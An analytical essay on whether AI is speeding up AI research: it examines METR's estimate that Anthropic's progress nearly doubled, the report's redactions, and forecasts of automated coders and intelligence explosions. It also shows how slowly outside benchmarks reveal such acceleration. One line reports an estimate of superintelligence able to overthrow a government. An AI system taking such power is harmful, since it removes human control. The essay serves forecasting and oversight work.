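METR explains, in a text reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a large acceleration would normally be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the overall pace. Most of the METR staff on the project still came to accept the doubling.

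METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, though Anthropic's training compute could still have been growing. The extra progress must have come from better algorithms, better data and other improvements, and progress in these areas must have sped up by more than overall progress did. In the example from Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithms contribute equally to a normal year's progress, say one unit each. A pace of 1.9 times normal is then 3.8 units a year. If compute still contributes one unit, everything else contributes 2.8, which is 2.8 times its earlier rate.

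This is compatible with the critics' point that Anthropic's total compute spending was growing even faster than its progress, because total spending also covers experiments and running finished models. Extra chips for experiments might have caused some of the acceleration without appearing in the training figures.

### What the unreleased models changed

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae explains. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

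These models matter beyond the extra 0.2 because, as thezvi notes, with only the public models someone could argue that the Mythos generation was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. A jump and a faster pace can look the same over one year. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 15 points a year on an index and then gained 28.5 in one year, 1.9 times as many. The developer might have been progressing at the new rate all year, or it might have kept its old rate and made a single discovery worth 13.5 points.

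Later models can show whether the jump was a single gain or the start of a faster pace. Over the next six months, the old rate would add 7.5 points and the new rate about 14. Anthropic's unreleased models fit the faster pace better, and thezvi thinks they rule out a single jump.

The check covers only three models over about four months, and a second lucky discovery could also have raised their scores. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's confidence interval, so the new models are better evidence that the acceleration continued than of its size. But an analyst with only the public models couldn't have run this check.

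### How much of it AI caused

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but considers this number very uncertain. It thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, its own effect is smaller than the headline figure. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9, and AI's share of that is 0.72:

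AI's multiple = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This supposes that the causes add together. If they multiply each other instead, AI's share is 80 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale:

AI's multiple = 1.9^0.8 = 1.67

Either way, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so overall progress can have doubled even though AI alone has not yet doubled it. The next table applies the same share to the rest of METR's range.

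| Overall pace | AI's multiple if causes add | AI's multiple if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.28 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

For AI alone to double the pace, the overall pace would have to be about 2.3 or 2.4 times the old one. That is well inside the confidence interval, so METR's data don't rule out a doubling from AI.

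In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company was comparing its research with what the same research would be like without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 instead compares the present with the past, so Anthropic could have been right even though that figure was close to two. METR still thought the public report understated the acceleration.

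AI may nevertheless have more than doubled the pace of *algorithmic* progress. In the earlier example, the pace of progress from everything except training compute rose from 1 to 2.8. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, it raised the pace to about 2.4 times the old rate. Algorithmic progress matters most for the feedback loop, because training compute depends largely on how many chips a company can buy.

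By Cotra's square-root rule, a factor of 2.4 requires staff to work about six times as fast. That is between the fourfold speedup they reported in March and the 12-fold speedup they reported in October, so the polls are compatible with a doubling, but also with many other possibilities. Infobae reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

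Anthropic's staff already had Claude Code for part of METR's baseline period, before October 2025, so the baseline rate probably includes some acceleration by AI. The 80 per cent applies only to the increase since October 2025. AI's total effect, compared with a company that had never used it, would be somewhat larger.

### Reasons the figure could be wrong

METR lists reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI measures tasks with easily checked answers, which developers can train models on more effectively than vague tasks. Progress on what METR calls "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may have sped up less, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues make this a serious concern, because the agents did all the engineering but still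 wrote papers that experts rejected. A doubled pace on checkable tasks wouldn't show that agents were improving any faster at messy ones.

METR sees reasons to think the earlier rate, for 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually low, which would make the multiple too high. If a more typical rate would have been a fifth higher, the multiple would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR adds that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

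However, METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. A yearly average hides such a rise. If the pace had climbed steadily from 1 in October 2025 to 2.8 in October 2026, it would average 1.9 for the year, but by the end it would be nearly three times what it was at the start. METR also says that AECI scores have sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects, and that further automation of research could speed up progress again.

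These errors wouldn't simply cancel out, because the doubts about messy tasks concern which kind of progress has accelerated, while the rising growth rates concern how fast progress is now. Anthropic's models could be improving at nearly three times the old rate on coding problems while their ability to choose research directions improves hardly any faster than before.

### What the insiders couldn't settle

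METR looked for anything that might stop the progress within a year. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

That admission is one of the most useful parts of the assessment. If METR had stopped a few weeks earlier, it might have published a different answer using the same company's data, even though the two people helping it interpret the data were the ones it considered best informed.

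METR's own staff disagreed too. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Anthropic's researchers had this trouble even with access to the scores, the accounts and the unreleased models, so outsiders' limited access isn't the only source of the uncertainty.

METR's entire confidence interval lies above 1, so there is good evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster. The disagreement is over how much faster, what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. To judge how close it is to the self-sustaining threshold, a developer needs to know the cause and whether the acceleration will continue, and it can't learn either from the scores alone.

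METR's list of possible bottlenecks also leaves out human judgement. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If so, the time people have to choose and check work could limit the next speedup, even if chips and data are plentiful.

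### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted parts. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The redactions removed most of the key evidence behind those conclusions, including METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

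METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. It concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should on a question this important.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defends them in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He says the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about.

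This is a good argument for hiding methods. If Anthropic has found a much better way to train models, describing it would help every competitor. The argument for hiding totals is weaker. Rivals who saw a figure for how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing would learn that faster progress is possible, which they already know from the headline, but not how to achieve it. The argument for hiding the analysis of bottlenecks is somewhere in between, because knowing which approaches still have room to improve might help a rival.

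Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If nobody leaked the full version, lawmakers could then read it without competitors seeing it, which would address much of McCandlish's objection.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published AECI figures. He may be right, since METR says it found the hidden evidence more informative. But METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Evidence can be informative because it reveals a complication, so the redacted pages may not all point towards faster progress.

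### Whether Anthropic passed its own threshold

Anthropic says it may soon meet its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company already has, though she didn't work on the project or see the unredacted version.

The attribution calculation doesn't refute her, because the policy's two conditions can be met even if AI's own multiple is below two. The conditions are that Anthropic observes or expects the overall pace to double and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Even METR's more cautious statement, that AI probably caused a majority of the acceleration, would satisfy the second condition.

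The first condition is closer. METR's best estimate from the AECI is just under 2, and the confidence interval extends further above that estimate than below it. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a wider upper half), the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about 40 per cent. If AI's share is 80 per cent, the chance that its own multiple is above 2 is only about 13 to 20 per cent.

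METR's baseline also differs slightly from the policy's. METR compares the present rate with an average, whereas the policy's threshold is double the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. If that fastest rate was 10 per cent above METR's average, 1.9 becomes about 1.7. Anthropic could defend its position on these grounds, but it hasn't published the baseline needed to check this.

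Cotra's better argument rests on the word "expects". METR found no clear obstacle for the next 12 months and some signs that growth was still speeding up. A company that has nearly doubled its pace and has no particular reason to expect a slowdown should probably expect to double it. So Cotra seems to be right on a plain reading of the policy, even though METR's data don't prove that the pace had doubled by October.

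### Why a doubled pace doesn't settle the matter

Meeting that threshold would not show that Anthropic had passed the self-sustaining threshold, because METR compared two periods while the company was growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it didn't observe what would happen if compute stopped growing or Anthropic stopped hiring.

Even if AI caused the entire doubling, the feedback loop could still be too weak to keep accelerating progress. A new model might make research twice as fast, but the improvements that follow might each add less to the speed of later research. If the company then froze its other inputs, progress would settle at a higher pace or slow down again. METR saw no strong diminishing returns of this kind, so it considers further acceleration a significant risk, but it acknowledges that it may be missing an important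 bottleneck.

Anthropic could make a rough test with numbers it already has. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself if each index point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, which doubles productivity in five points. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the most capable internal model in October. If those models are five points apart or less, and the AECI uses about the same scale as Epoch's index, the staff's answers would imply that the company is at or past the threshold. If the models are ten points apart, the gain is only about 7 per cent a point, roughly half the rate required.

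Anthropic knows how far apart the two models are, but not whether the doubling its staff reported in a Slack poll was real.

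## Forecasts, surveys and interviews

No measurement yet establishes how close a developer is to the self-sustaining threshold, so people who need an answer rely partly on expert judgement, which researchers have collected through interviews, surveys and forecasting models. The reported dates range from 2027 to the next century, but much of that variation arises because researchers asked about different events.

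### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers had invited 182 people.

The study defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth, for instance because compute might run short. Most therefore thought an explosion was possible, but they didn't necessarily expect one. In the study's best-known finding, 20 of the 25 participants called automated AI research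 one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but people can say that about an event they consider unlikely.

Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. One academic said raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies need to impress investors.

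The divide isn't absolute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and professors from several universities among its authors.

Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds. The most common answer was better coding, and one participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. About a year later, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast, but this came from an informal poll, which could not establish whether the milestone had passed. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep such models internal, so outsiders might not see the milestone.

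The sample wasn't random, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

### METR's pilot study

METR (2025) asked for probabilities instead. It and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions, such as the top 2 per cent in a US government tournament.

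The main question used effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. METR asked how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, an acceleration multiple of three.

| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

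Both groups expected to learn little from better results on day-long research tasks, since many already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. METR concluded that month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The experts thought a tripling was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

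The expert median barely moved in the second row, which is odd if success at month-long projects is important evidence. But the median of eight answers depends only on the middle two, so the other six experts could have changed their minds without affecting it. METR calls the results only suggestive and says some participants may have understood the question differently. A tripling that came from buying chips would also count, although both groups thought that unlikely.

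The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

### How the AI Futures Project dates an automated coder

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The group's forecasting model predicts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the group described three ways of estimating when AI will reach this milestone.

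**Time horizon.** The original method extrapolates the trend in METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The forecasters have to guess how long a task AI must complete to count as an automated coder, and they admit that any finite length may be too short. They also disagree about how sharply the trend will steepen.

**Coding uplift.** The group prefers this method, which extends the trend in how much faster AI makes software engineers. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate:

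months left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. Reaching 20 would take log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters then guess how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder.

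Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The uplift method's date also depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. It is May 2029 if current uplift is 1.2, which is consistent with METR's experiments, and September 2027 if it is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring.

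AI Futures Project last stated its forecasters' medians for an automated coder in words in spring 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. By August their forecasts were slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

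In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) switched to a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. An AI that can replace the researchers should also be able to do their coding, so their forecast implies an automated coder by 2027 as well.

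### Panels that give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a three-year panel of forecasters. Its expert members include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

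The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panellists must agree that it exists. The forecast dates assume that this happens before 2100, to which both groups give an 80 per cent chance. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be roughly 2057. The experts give a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20 per cent without the assumption.

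Asking what a panel will agree on makes a vague question answerable, but people can misread the results. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers objected that it had presented predictions about other panellists' answers as probabilities of the events themselves (the correction is in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*). Answers to the AGI question are similarly predictions of when experts will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after a company has built it.

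In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The combined forecast was an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When researchers were asked instead about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date was 2116. The two answers are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks.

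### Different events and different beliefs

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best humans without AI | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | A company would sooner lose its engineers than its coding AI | Not clearly stated | Mid-2028 |
| FRI experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
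| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |

None of these events is the self-sustaining threshold, which a project could cross before or after any of them.

Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone can consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI, as FRI defines it, in 2035 if, for example, they think AI will master coding and experiments long before law or management.

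Other disagreements remain even when people are discussing the same event. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil put it at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at over 50. Those are odds of about one to four and at least one to one. To reach Kokotajlo's estimate, Erdil would need evidence at least four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Ord's doubts about conceptual research and Naam's low estimate of the loop are also disagreements of this kind.

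### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

Most of the forecasts that can be checked against METR's November assessment were too low. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's figures imply about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a multiple that high by November. The team METR sent to Anthropic hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

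In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. By October, Anthropic's scores on a different measure were still rising at the faster rate. The prediction could yet come true in 2027.

METR's uncertainty about its estimate makes it less clear that these forecasts missed. METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace had increased by a factor of only 1.3, in which case AI's own multiple would be about 1.24 and Greenblatt's range would be right. The forecasters revised their views to fit METR's estimate, which may change.

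*AI 2027* looked too fast in August and too slow in November, but the two assessments used different measures. In August, its creators combined many measures, some far behind schedule, and judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. In November, they used only one measure and calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, and the group found no sign of this. Its dates were not every author's best guess. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

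The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. Superforecasters usually predict less progress than experts when the two groups disagree, but they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030.

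People who forecast benchmark results well might not forecast self-improvement well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey in which about half the questions were about benchmarks related to AI R&D and the rest about effects such as revenue and cyberattacks. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still misjudge how much AI speeds up research.

### Revisions after METR's report

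Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given a 50 per cent chance before 2029 and now also expects it in 2027. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself when, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

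These revisions come from several experts but rest heavily on one report about one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". If METR overestimated the acceleration, most of the new forecasts are too early. Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. The question casts doubt on the AI Futures Project's revenue method, which assumes that revenue rises with capability.

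Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. He argues that the companies had already described much of this acceleration and that other people should have believed them sooner. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

### Do insiders forecast better?

In the 2025 interviews, the company researchers saw a clearer path to automated research than the academics did, and a year later AI was doing much more of the research. This counts somewhat in the insiders' favor, but they described a path without giving dated probabilities, so nobody can score their answers.

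Estimates for spring 2026 are more mixed. Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubted the staff's figure.

In one of its November calculations, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI's multiple was 1.2 in May. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress, that requires algorithmic progress at 1.4 times its old rate. By Cotra's square-root rule, staff would have been working about twice as fast (1.4² = 1.96), which is much closer to Greenblatt's estimate than to the staff's. The same arithmetic gives a speedup of about six in October. The staff reported up to 12 at that point, and Greenblatt's forecast for the year was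 too low. So the insiders may have exaggerated the size of the speedup while judging its direction better than he did.

Anthropic's official forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was probably too early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6 per cent under its own definition. At the end of November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI still couldn't build its own successor. But METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, so insiders have made mistakes in both directions.

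The strongest sign of an insider advantage is that METR's staff changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's data. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he wrote this afterwards, so it doesn't show that he could have predicted them. FRI's panel could provide a fairer test, because it asks company staff and outsiders the same questions in advance. Until enough of those questions resolve, there is little evidence that insiders make better forecasts, despite good evidence that they have better information.

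### Median dates and warning time

Suppose two forecasters both give 2030 as their median date for AI that outperforms experts at all cognitive work. The first expects an automated coder in 2027, and the second expects one in late 2029. If people treat the automated coder as the warning, the first forecaster expects about three years' notice and the second a few months. The shared median doesn't show this difference, because notice depends on the gap between the warning and the event.

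Forecasters are very unsure how long the gap between the automated coder and expert-level AI will be. Halstead adjusted his simulations so that some cap it at two years, while others set no maximum. In a quarter of cases he also imposed a minimum of six months, to account for unknown bottlenecks.

People also have to recognise the warning. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025 but published its estimate 13 months later, in November 2026. With a delay like that, the second forecaster would learn about the automated coder after the event that the coder was supposed to signal. Christiano doubts that companies' risk assessments are mature enough for them to notice in time when things start to go wrong.

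Waiting for forecasts to become more certain doesn't necessarily help. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast for an automated coder, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. The forecasters would probably become more confident if the expected date seemed to be getting closer or staying about the same, and might become less confident if it moved further away, so greater certainty would tend to come when less time was left.

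Lifland's revision shows how relying on a forecast can leave little time to prepare. In August 2026, his median forecast put a superhuman AI researcher more than three years away. If one arrived in July 2027, anyone who had relied on that median and changed their plans that November would have had eight months to prepare.

A company that needs two years to secure its models should ask how likely self-improving AI is within two years. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but he gives a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

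## Comparing projects from the outside

Most analysts can't see a company's internal data, so they compare the scores of released models. Two series, the ECI and METR's time horizon, go back far enough to show a change of pace. Both have risen faster since 2024. Neither clearly shows whether progress sped up again in late 2025, when METR thinks Anthropic's pace began to double.

### The ECI record

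The ECI frontier is the highest score that any released model has reached so far. Epoch AI lists every model that set a new record, including these:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

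Epoch AI has given two dates, five months apart, for the clearest acceleration in its own data. One analysis puts it in September 2024, when the first reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, appeared. These models work through a problem in text before they answer. Since then, the frontier has risen in a fairly straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another analysis puts the change in April 2024, when the pace went from about 8 points a year to about 15.

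Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later models' results. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning did best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A fourth measure, which limits models to five attempts at writing working code, without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

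The frontier rose by 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025, then at a pace of 15 points a year until June 2026. If each score is uncertain by two points, the 2026 pace could easily be wrong by five or six points a year, which is more than the apparent acceleration.

The same data look different for Anthropic alone. Its scores rose by about 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22.4 points a year from then until Fable 5. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, the same multiple Anthropic gave in its Haiku system card. But the multiple falls to 1.4 if the second period ends with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower.

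The frontier includes only the best model at any time, so one company's acceleration may not show up in it. If a company is 7 points behind the leader and improves by 28 points a year while the leader improves by 14, it will take six months to catch up. Until then, the frontier will keep rising by 14 points a year.

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about six months of progress ahead of its predecessor on Anthropic's index after only two months. Catching up was again one of the harmless explanations Todd considered. He also thought Anthropic might have made an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but it needed the company's internal figures to do so.

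The scale itself can also change. On 4 November 2026, Epoch changed how it calculates the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A Globaïa dashboard that uses Epoch's data puts the frontier at 174, compared with 166 for the leading model in September. It also scores GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, although GPT-4 hasn't changed. Some of the apparent eight-point jump may therefore come from the new method.

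### Time horizons and the 30-hour limit

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. An AI agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR estimates this from how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, using more than a hundred software tasks.

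At the end of 2024, the best available model had a time horizon of 41 minutes. A year later, the best model that METR had tested reached 2 hours 53 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). Todd cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 14 hours in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons* calculated a growth rate of tenfold a year from METR's January update. At that rate, a 14-hour horizon would grow to 30 hours in about four months.

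Todd estimated from Anthropic's index that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of around 40 hours. METR couldn't measure a horizon that long because the longest task in its test takes 30 hours. It reported only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. To estimate it, METR needs enough tasks on which the agent often fails. If an agent completes three quarters of even the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any of them, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve METR assumes. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and one with a 100-hour horizon could get almost the same results.

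The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, so it will remain useful as a measure for longer. Todd expected it to be about six hours for Mythos Preview and called this one of the main results to watch. Naam reports that METR estimated three hours, so the model's lead was smaller on this test than Anthropic's index had suggested.

METR can add longer tasks, but that makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. When METR enlarged the test in January, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed different software to run.

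Analysts can also convert ECI scores into time horizons. Naam uses a rule of thumb from Epoch that a gain of five ECI points roughly doubles the horizon, so 14 points a year would double it every 4.3 months. The conversion extends the series but adds no independent evidence, because the converted figures are ECI scores in different units.

### How long a change of pace takes to show

Suppose the ECI frontier has been rising by 15 points a year, companies release eight leading models a year at even intervals, and each score falls about 2 points above or below the trend. Two points is realistic for recent models. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.

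Now the pace changes. An analyst fits a line to the models released since the change and compares its slope with the old rate. The uncertainty in the slope is

standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

The sum grows with both the number of models and the length of time they cover, so the uncertainty shrinks quickly. The last two columns of the table show the true change divided by the standard error. Analysts commonly treat a result of 2 or more as a real difference.

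| Months since the change | Models | Standard error (points a year) | Pace doubles (15 to 30) | Pace rises 30% (15 to 19.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 22.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 10 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 |

The analyst has about an even chance of noticing a doubling after about six months, or a 30 per cent rise after slightly more than a year. The chance is no better than even because the scatter is as likely to hide the change as to exaggerate it. For a chance of about five in six, the analyst needs seven or eight months for the doubling and sixteen months for the smaller rise.

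The example also assumes that the analyst knows the old rate exactly. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put it at 15.5 points a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 13 to 18. That uncertainty hardly affects when the analyst can detect a doubling, but it delays detection of a 30 per cent rise by about three months.

The release schedule adds another delay. If companies release models three months after training them, a doubling becomes visible about nine months after it begins. An analyst who follows a single company has fewer models to compare. With four models a year, a doubling takes up to nine months to detect and a 30 per cent rise takes about eighteen months, not counting the release delay.

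On the other hand, the models that set records have stayed within about 1.2 points of their trend on average. With so little scatter, the analyst could detect a 30 per cent rise in about nine months. But a model sets a record only if it beats all earlier ones, which filters out low scores and makes the trend look smoother than it is.

None of this would reveal a project that had only just passed the self-sustaining threshold. If the pace rose by only 0.6 points a year, as in the example from Burtsev's model, an analyst with data on eight models a year would need about four years to detect the change.

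### METR's search for faster discoveries

If AI is speeding up research, the results might also appear outside benchmarks. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

Reports of security flaws rose sharply:

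| Software | Flaws in all of 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

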